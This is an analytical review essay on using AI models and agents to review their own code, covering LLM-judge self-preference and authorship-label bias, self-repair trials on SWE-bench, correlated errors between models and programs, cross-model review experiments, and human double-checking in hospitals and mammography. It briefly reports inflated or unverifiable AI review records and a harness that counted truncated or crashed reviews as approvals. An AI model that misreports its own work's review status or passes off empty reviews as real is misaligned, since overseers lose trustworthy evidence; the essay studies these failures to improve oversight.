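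A team can keep a model's preference for documentation from affecting its reviews by formatting all code the same way first. But the finding also shows how an agent could approve of its own habits without recognising its own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) offers similar evidence for prose. It re-examined data behind the claim that models favour text by other models over text by people, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

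### What an authorship label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor. Each of ten models, all but two from 2026, chose the 20 story ingredients it thought would work best together from a list of 200, each one sentence long. The models then scored their own and each other's choices from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

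Seven of the ten models gave their own choices a higher average score, by 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.09 for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's choices highly, so its high scores for itself were mostly justified. The researchers adjusted for how good each model's choices were and how strict each judge was. They also excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for more than four fifths of their ratings. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

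They then told each judge that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The same sets scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, regardless of who had actually chosen them. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six raised their scores for these sets and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labelled as its own, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's, by 0.34. A team therefore can't count on any one label being neutral for every model, so it is safer not to mention the author.

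This effect is similar in size to the one Khullar and colleagues measured, although it seems to contradict their finding that stating authorship hardly matters. Half a point on a 10-point scale is 5% of the scale, and 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7%. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of leaving the patch in the conversation, while Chae and colleagues had no larger effect to compare theirs with. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Whether 20 ingredients make a good story is a matter of taste, and a label can influence a judgment more when there is less to check. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and lowered the feasibility score.

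Labeling an argument as a model's own can also make the model more willing to change its mind. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to their answers. When the prompt added that the model had produced the counterargument itself in an earlier session, the share of answers abandoned rose for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Models seem to give more weight to whatever is labeled as their own, including an argument that their current answer is wrong.

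Information about authorship is only one of many irrelevant cues that can influence a judge of code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes to pairs of programs and tests or changed their presentation, in twelve ways, without changing the code itself. Some notes said that one version came from the judge's own model family, that most developers preferred it, or that it was a refined draft. Several cues moved verdicts towards the version they favoured, which raised accuracy when that version was right and lowered it when it was wrong. Even a remark about formatting and trivia reduced one GPT judge's accuracy on tests from 77% to 63%. An agent's own description of its change may contain several such remarks.

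### Whether a second pass improves the work

A fair rating is of limited use if the agent can't act on it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models' answers tended to get worse when they tried to find and fix errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. For code, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that the gains from repair were often modest compared with putting the same effort into fresh attempts. Repairs improved when a stronger model or a person explained the fault. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that models often leave an error alone in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from somebody else.

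*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models favor their own drafts. It offered four models a fix to a draft they had written, after a program had confirmed that the fix was correct. They were little or no more reluctant to accept it than a model that hadn't written the draft. The difficulty in revising their own work therefore seems to lie mainly in finding the fault. This agrees with *RefineBench*, where models improved much more once somebody told them what was missing.

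A convincing self-criticism also doesn't show that a model has found the cause of its error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, learned the correct answer, and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, often about its own reasoning, but the stereotype it criticized influenced its choices more than any other model's.

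Some reported gains from self-correction are also misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined small and medium-sized models that always revised their answers. Much of the apparent change in accuracy came from answers whose format the scoring program couldn't read before the revision or couldn't read after it. Little came from better reasoning. The paper also reports that an earlier study, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), found that self-correction helps on some tasks where the model can check its answer against explicit constraints, but fails on open reasoning. Checking that a euro invoice prints "€100.00" is a task with an explicit constraint.

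The trials closest to self-review by a coding agent appeared in September 2026. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. In a second pass, the agent followed a written guide for inspecting its assumptions and tracing how the code would run, but it was not allowed to run tests. The researchers then graded both versions with the benchmark's tests.

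The second pass repaired eight of the 93 patches that had failed and broke two of the 407 that had passed, raising the total that passed from 407 to 413. That improvement is small enough to be luck. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, ten changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. One of the breakages was a new guard in SymPy, a mathematics library, that read a variable before it was assigned a value. The study's tracker had recorded both broken patches as solved until the researchers checked it against the test reports.

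These totals may understate what the review achieved. It also changed 86 patches that passed the tests both before and after the change, and the researchers marked 60 of these as possibly correcting a defect that the tests don't reveal. They ran new checks on nine of the 60 and confirmed in six cases that the first patch had mishandled behavior that the issue or documentation supported. The other 51 cases depend mostly on someone's reading of the code, so the true number of repairs is unknown, but it is probably more than eight.

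The guide itself may not have contributed anything. The 500-task trial didn't compare guided review with ordinary review, but Zhai and colleagues report a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.8 that did. Both kinds of review continued from the conversation in which Claude had written the patch. Of 44 selected tasks, the original patches solved 33, the patches after guided review also solved 33, and those after ordinary review solved 32. Guided review took an average of 828 seconds and ordinary review 597. Neither kind of review increased the number of tasks solved, though a modest benefit could have gone undetected in a sample this small.

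Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, let the reviewing agent run tests. They used a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on the same 500 tasks. After submitting a patch, the agent could reread the code, run tests and revise its work up to three times. The table compares this with other ways of using the effort.

| Procedure | Tasks solved, of 500 | Agent steps |
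|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,332 |
| One patch, then up to three passes of self-review | 184 | 189,371 |
| Repeated attempts without feedback | 213 | 139,632 |
| Eight attempts | 234 | 275,943 |
| Search guided by running a reproduction with and without the patch | 264 | 132,697 |

Self-review took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer tasks. These were separate runs, so the difference may be due to chance, but self-review showed no sign of helping. The main reason is that 78% to 85% of the review passes left the code unchanged. The agent also almost never moved to a different part of the program, so if it had first edited the wrong file, it generally kept inspecting that file. Starting again took fewer steps than self-review and worked better.

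The best procedure also relied on the agent's own work, in this case a reproduction, which is a short program meant to trigger the reported fault. The harness ran the reproduction on the code with and without the patch. If it failed without the patch and passed with it, the patch had changed the behaviour in question. If it passed both times, it had never triggered the fault, so the harness gave the patch no credit and stopped searching in that location. The procedure also tried several locations and ran the project's existing tests, but the double run mattered most. Without it, the share of tasks solved fell from 52.8% to 47.4%, close to the result for eight plain attempts.

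Before training, half of the model's tests didn't state the expected result and could fail only if the program crashed. Mohsin and colleagues later trained the model by rewarding correct patches and tests that caught deliberately faulty versions of those patches. On 270 tasks held out of the training, its first-attempt success rate rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. So a model's ability to check its own code isn't fixed, though even after this training, only 41.7% of the patches that passed its tests in a mixed collection were correct.

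At the invoicing company, a reproduction might create a euro invoice and check that it shows "€100.00". It would fail on the old program and pass on the new one, which is good evidence that the printed invoice now works. But the yearly summary would still add euros as if they were dollars, and the agent that overlooked this would have had no reason to write a reproduction for it.

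## Whether a fresh session or a different model sees what the author missed

A fair evaluator can still miss the yearly summary that adds euros as if they were dollars. Suppose a model gives a change the same verdict whoever wrote it and however the conversation presents it, so it has neither self-preference nor self-attribution bias. If it tends to overlook yearly reports when it checks how a program handles currencies, it will pass the agent's change, as it would if someone else had written it. A blind spot is a kind of fault that a given author or reviewer regularly misses. If author and reviewer have the same blind spots, even a fair review adds little.

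### Why two reviewers miss the same faults

Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s while trying to make safety-critical software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two of them will both fail on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately isn't enough to make failures independent. Their argument also applies to reviewers, with "misses fault *x*" in place of "fails on input *x*".

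Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from some population misses fault *x*. The population might be all the engineers at a company, or all the sessions one could start with a certain model. The average of θ over all faults, E[θ], is the share of faults that one reviewer misses. Now draw two reviewers who never communicate. For any particular fault, one reviewer's miss has no effect on the other's, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². The share of all faults that both miss is the average of these squares. By the definition of variance,

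P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent. The variance measures how much the faults differ in how hard they are to notice. It can't be negative, so on average two reviewers from the same population never do better than they would if their misses were independent, and they do equally well only if every fault is equally hard to notice.

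Suppose a reviewer has a 0.1 probability of missing each fault in the easier half and a 0.7 probability of missing each fault in the harder half. On average, the reviewer misses 40% of all faults. If two such reviewers' misses were independent across all faults, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Instead, both miss (0.01 + 0.49) / 2 = 25%, because they tend to miss the same harder faults. The difference of 0.09, or nine percentage points, is the variance of the miss probability across faults.

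The faults that the first reviewer misses are mostly hard ones. In the example, seven of the eight missed faults come from the harder half, so the second reviewer misses 62.5% of those eight instead of 40%. The same applies to an author, whose reviewer sees only the faults the author failed to notice. If author and reviewer are sessions of the same model and overlook the same things, the reviewer gets faults that this model is bad at noticing.

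More reviewers help, but less than they would if their misses were independent. In the example, about 1.4% of the faults get past all ten reviewers, compared with about 0.01% if their misses were independent. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. A majority vote among five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have reduced it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently.

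How a team combines the verdicts also matters. If any reviewer can stop a change, each additional reviewer helps to catch faults but also adds needless objections. If the majority decides, additional reviewers can make things worse, because a panel's majority will usually miss a fault that most reviewers would miss. In the example, a majority vote among three reviewers misses 40.6% of the faults, slightly more than one reviewer alone. A very large panel would catch all the easier faults but none of the harder ones, which make up half of the total.

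Paina and colleagues reran models on the same code and found that the results varied between runs. So θ is not always 0 or 1, as it would be if every session of a model missed the same faults, and a second session can find faults that the first missed. Some of what it finds is new simply because it is another attempt, and would be new even if the author had made that attempt.

### Reviewers of different kinds

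Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the argument to programs that teams write by different methods, which correspond to reviewers from different populations, such as two models. Each kind of reviewer now has its own probabilities, θ_A and θ_B, and the share of faults that both miss is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those faults tend to be easy for B, and then the pair does better than it would if A and B missed faults independently. The table pairs the reviewer from the example, now called A, with four possible partners.

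| Partner of A | Partner misses A's easier faults | Partner misses A's harder faults | Independence predicts | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another reviewer like A | 10% | 70% | 16% | 25% |
| Finds all faults equally hard | 40% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Opposite strengths | 70% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| Opposite strengths, but weaker | 90% | 60% | 30% | 25.5% |

The last partner has different blind spots from A, and the covariance is negative, yet the pair misses slightly more than two reviewers like A would. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn managers about this case, where a partner is very different but still the wrong choice because it isn't good enough.

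They also point out that nobody can justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, so somebody has to measure how often two kinds of reviewer miss the same faults. The formulas describe averages over many possible reviewers, and a particular pair may do much better or worse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known measurement is by Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar readings, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 randomly generated tests, the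 researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

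Some shared mistakes were misunderstandings of the mathematics. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can treat one point as the corner of an angle and check whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these values. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others.

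The result started a long dispute. The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent N-version programming. He and several former students argued that the experiment had used a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer that they had concluded only that independence failed for this problem. They could find no evidence that the critics' later study had tested independence. Their own programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than those in the only earlier Los Angeles study with a published failure rate, although that study may have used harder test cases. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran a similar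 test on 20 programs and also rejected independence.

Part of the dispute was about the specification. The critics' specification was 64 pages long, compared with six in the 1986 experiment, and it prescribed many of the algorithms. The critics admitted in their report that part of it was overspecified, which had limited the variety of the programs. A detailed specification can prevent misunderstandings, but it can also lead every author to make the same mistake. The same is true when a planner agent writes one specification for both the generator and the evaluator.

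Littlewood and colleagues note that groups of three programs using a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. This suggests that using separate authors reduces failures, but by much less than multiplying their programs' failure rates would predict.

### The same specification, given to agents

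Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent products running 23 models. They gave each combination of product and model the 1986 specification and asked for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The result is relevant to Monperrus's own proposal to replace most human reviewers with independent agents.

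In a million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

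Changing the agent product didn't get rid of this mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the two programs came from different products and each failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language didn't help any more than changing the product did. Every product except Codex produced at least one accepted program with faults.

A majority vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average for single programs. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it did much less to prevent failures from the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, the single program failed 429 times and the group of three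 failed 419 times.

The agents in this experiment only wrote code. Reviewing is a different task, and a model may recognise a wrong formula that it would have written itself. The experiment also used one small problem, with only one program per combination. Still, a model that confuses the two circles when it writes may accept the same confusion when it reviews, and so may a model from another company.

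### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides more general evidence. It compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions, counting only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. With 71 models and about 14,000 questions that each had three wrong answers, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

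Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. A team that replaces a weak second reviewer with a strong one may therefore get fewer errors overall, but more of the remaining errors could be the same as the author's. Kim and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who measured similarity differently and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

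Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who make mistakes would also agree more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, which could explain part of the trend among accurate models. Even so, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was often largest for models from the same company.

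A program can go wrong in far more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Choosing the same wrong answer is also different from overlooking the same fault. Measuring what a second reviewer adds requires giving several reviewers the same faulty work and comparing what they find.

### Thirty pieces of work with 150 planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, all in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. Song then ran 900 review sessions, three for each piece in each of ten arrangements. The reviewers were Claude and three models from other companies, and a program compared their findings with the list of planted errors.

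The table shows seven of the arrangements. Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
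| Claude, new session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, new session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Reviewing in a new session instead of the same one raised F1 from 27.1% to 28.6%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Recall was slightly lower in the new session, so the small gain came from fewer findings that matched nothing on the list. Unlike the same-session reviewer, the new-session reviewer couldn't see the original request. A new session that could see it scored lower than the same-session review. Of the arrangements Song compared with the new session, only the second review in the same session differed significantly, and it scored worse.

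The new session mostly found the same errors. A new-session review and a same-session review shared 59.9% of all the findings that either one made. Two new Claude sessions shared 52.2%, so leaving the conversation changed Claude's findings no more than running the review again did. A new Claude session overlapped less with other models, sharing 46.1% of findings with GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

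Song then compared pairs of reviews. Two new Claude sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one new Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference.

GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was better at finding these errors, rather than because it was a different model. Its review in this comparison found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Song says the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

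In the mixed pair, Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. By a rough calculation, 35.9% of the errors would have been missed by both models if their misses were independent, but the actual figure was 43.3%. The two models still tended to miss the same errors, though they overlapped less than two sessions of Claude did. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58%.

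On the ten pieces of code, a new session of Claude, the author's model, scored an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same material and 37.2% when it also saw the request. On the tutorials, every reviewer from another company did better than Claude. Both results are tentative because there were only ten pieces of each kind, but the case for using a different model looks weaker for code than in the overall results.

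A second model can also make errors. Song used keywords to sort the other models' unmatched findings and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. Of these, 136 were claims that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist.

### What could be wrong with the figures

Song discloses that the records of Claude's own reviews contain no raw output, because another Claude session copied the findings into files. In one set of 30 same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that set because nobody could tell whether the reviews were real, and calls the remaining Claude records unverified. Song also excluded 14 reviews by other models that had crashed, run out of time or produced unreadable output.

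The matching program may also have made mistakes. It could credit a finding that named the right line for the wrong reason, and it counted a real fault that nobody had planted as a false alarm. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 new-session Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have given those 20 too little credit. The 56.7% result came from the best pairing Song could form from the three runs. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30% and 42.7%. Song also applied the comparison to older public data on 900 model responses, where a mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model.

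Claude planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about how well authors find faults they missed while writing. Compared with a planted error, a natural oversight such as the yearly summary might be harder for Claude to find and easier for another model. If so, the experiment understates the advantage of a different model. A better test would use faults that several models left in their own code by accident, and have each model review its own work and the others' work, with and without the original conversation.

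### Two agents reviewing each other's answers

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested review under conditions closer to ordinary use. In their pilot, Codex and Claude Code answered 20 questions about a real program, such as where a bug was or what the tests left out, and the other company's agent reviewed each answer. In eight cases, at least one of the reviewer's findings would have substantially improved the answer. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

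Claude's reviews of Codex contained such a finding in two of ten cases, and Codex's reviews of Claude did in six of ten. Xu and Chen don't treat this as a ranking, because the questions and their order differed and another Claude model decided which findings counted. They mention a study of 116 tasks by Xiang and colleagues (2026), in which review between Claude and Codex also worked better in one direction than the other. In that study, review sometimes made a correct answer worse.

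The pilot shows that an agent from another company can find important problems in an agent's finished answers. It doesn't show that the reviewing agent had to come from another company, because no agent's answers were given to a new session of the same model. None of the tasks involved changing code.

The most useful result for anyone building such a system is that the software connecting the agents can accept incomplete or failed reviews. An earlier version counted a review as complete even if the reviewer had received only part of the answer. In a test with artificial data, it accepted a "no problems" verdict after 1% of the text had arrived. A later version accepted verdicts from reviewers whose programs had crashed. A team that counts such verdicts as approvals could use a different model in a new session and still have no review.

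### Removing leniency without finding more faults

These results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, whose models judged their own patches better in a new context. In Song's experiment, a new session found no more of the errors.

The simplest explanation is that the experiments measured different failures. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the models could recognise the faults in the bad patches, since their ratings in a new context separated good from bad almost perfectly. But a model rated the bad patches too generously in its own conversation. In Song's experiment, reviewers missed most of the errors in every arrangement, and a new session can't correct a rating for a fault that the reviewer hasn't noticed. Song also asked for a list of errors rather than a score or a decision to approve, which leaves less room for leniency.

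At the invoicing company, a new session might rate the five special cases lower than their author did, because it doesn't have the author's reasons in its context. Neither rating accounts for the yearly summary if both sessions overlook it. The lower rating might still prompt someone to check the change more closely.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly by measuring ratings and findings on the same work. Song's comparison is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from a new session. In the first of the three runs, the new session had an F1 of 37.2%, against 25.7% for the same-session review. In the second run, the new session scored lower, and Song excluded the same-session records from the third.

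For a team choosing reviewers now, a new session is worth using because it costs little and removes a known source of leniency. To find more faults, the team should add a reviewer that is good at the task. If two are equally good, it should choose the one whose findings overlap less with the author's. The team can measure both skill and overlap by testing reviewers on its own past bugs. Knowing which company made a model is a poor substitute for those tests.

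Models may differ most on design direction. In a small side study, Song had three models examine two libraries in the roles of attacker, defender and architect. Their findings overlapped least in the architect role, at 7.5%. Nobody checked whether the findings were right, and one model returned nothing for one of the libraries in that role, which alone lowers the overlap. But if reviews by different models do raise different questions about a design, one might include the question of whether the company expects a third currency, even though no model could answer it.

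## What separating author and checker achieves among people

Regulators, hospitals and engineering firms separated author and checker long before anyone applied the practice to language models. Bringing in a second person can change three things at once: who judges the work, what they know about it, and what they stand to gain from the verdict. A few studies come close to changing only one of these.

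### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own reasoning without knowing it was theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and a reason supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and reason as the other participant's.

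Among those who didn't notice the swap, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, and the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar results. In that experiment, participants also had to give a quick answer first and justify it afterwards. Justifying their answers didn't help them find the wrong ones. Those who later missed the swap dropped 20% of their wrong answers at this stage and 24% of their right ones.

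The participants were no smarter the second time, so a different attitude to the argument seems to have been enough to make them judge it better. Khullar and colleagues found something similar when they moved a model's patch into a new conversation.

About half of the participants noticed the swap, however, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Those who noticed were more likely to have solved the problem correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention. The swap hid who wrote the argument, but it also made the argument oppose the participants' own view, because they believed they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine any argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. If so, a colleague who would also have written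 five special cases for euros may approve them as readily as their author would.

Research on proofreading is more mixed. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, found that writers were worse at spotting errors in their own text than in somebody else's, probably because composing a text makes it more familiar than reading it does, so writers see the words that ought to be there. But in experiments by the psychologist Betty Ann Levy in the 1980s, people who had already read a passage were better at finding misspellings in it than people who were new to it, perhaps because they needed less effort to follow the meaning. The harm therefore seems to come from having written the text rather than from knowing it well.

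### Programmers who check their own programs

In his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs. He argues that people who have just built something find it hard to switch to trying to break it. A programmer who has misunderstood the problem will also carry the same misunderstanding into the tests, as an agent would if it took "accept euros" too narrowly. Myers applied the rule to organisations too, since a team with a deadline has a reason not to look for faults that would delay it. He thought programmers could test their own work, but that other people would do it better. He considered the author the best person to fix a fault once somebody had found it.

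Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon University trusted authors more. In his Personal Software Process, published in the 1990s, programmers record every defect they make, turn the record into a personal checklist, and read their code against it before compiling or testing. Hayes and Over (1997) studied 298 engineers who took the training. For the median engineer, the density of defects left for unit testing fell by a factor of about 2.5.

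This is a much better result than the agents in Mohsin and colleagues' trial got from rereading their patches, but the evidence for it is weaker. The engineers counted their own defects, and the study had no comparison group that did the same exercises without the training. Johnson and Disney (1998) found more than 1,500 errors in the records from one such course. Humphrey still wanted colleagues to inspect the code after its author had reviewed it.

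The checklist may matter more than the rereading, because it gives authors information about their past mistakes that they can't get from the work in front of them. A programmer who once forgot a yearly report would have "yearly reports" on the list and would probably find the yearly report that still assumes dollars.

### When the second checker knows the first answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's five millilitres", and the second looks at the syringe and agrees.

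*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 92.5% got a primed check, 6.5% got an incomplete check or none, and 1% (36 doses) got an independent check. Double-checking had no clear effect on errors. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

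This null result applies to primed checks, as the study included only 36 independent ones, too few to show whether those work. Where a second check was optional, nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which makes the check more than a formality. But the checks weren't assigned at random, and nurses who ask for them may also be more careful to begin with.

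Few trials have assigned nurses to single or double checks, and those trials are imperfect. Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared the two over 129,234 doses in three geriatric wards and found 2.98 errors per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. That is about one fewer error in every 1,200 doses, and the count depended partly on staff reporting their own mistakes. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency with 43 pairs of nurses. A wrong dose got past 91% of the pairs who followed the single-check procedure and 67% of those who double-checked. A wrong drug got past 46% of the single-check pairs and none of the double-check pairs. However, the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, and nurses may be warier of it whatever the rules require.

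Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, conclude that the evidence on double-checking's effect on errors is still mixed, partly because studies often count a recorded second check as a real one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends using independent checks selectively.

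A little arithmetic shows how much a primed check can lose. Suppose that each nurse, working alone, misses 20% of wrong doses, and that all wrong doses are equally hard to notice. If the nurses check independently, 4% get past both. Now suppose that the second nurse hears the first nurse's answer and simply accepts it in a share *c* of cases. The share of wrong doses that get past both is then

0.2 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2]

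If the second nurse accepts the first nurse's answer half the time, 12% of wrong doses get through. If the second nurse accepts it nine times in ten, 18.4% get through, which is hardly better than with one nurse alone.

Hearing the first answer can also narrow what the second person looks at. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. The nurses went over the incorrect step together and accepted it in 14 cases, and didn't discuss it in the other 15. A resuscitation is an unusually hard setting for careful checking, but an agent creates a similar problem when it asks a reviewer to confirm its five euro cases, because the yearly summary isn't one of them.

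Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each drug and the second check was "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao and colleagues also cite interruptions, time pressure and having no colleague free. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior one, and each nurse may rely on the other to have checked properly.

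### Two readers for one mammogram

Double reading of mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, has produced better evidence. Double reading is standard in Europe, while a single reader is usual in the United States. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and in many programmes a third reader, the arbiter, settles disagreements.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who did not know each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, 82 of whom had cancer. With only the first reader, that screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers found. The second readers also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer, between six and seven for each extra cancer found. Of the women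 recalled only by the second reader, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those recalled by the first. This difference would be expected if the first reader had already found most of the obvious cases, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies.

In England, breast cancer screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared the two practices using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. If the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too when that decision was visible. When it was hidden, the odds of a recall were about 8% lower overall, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible.

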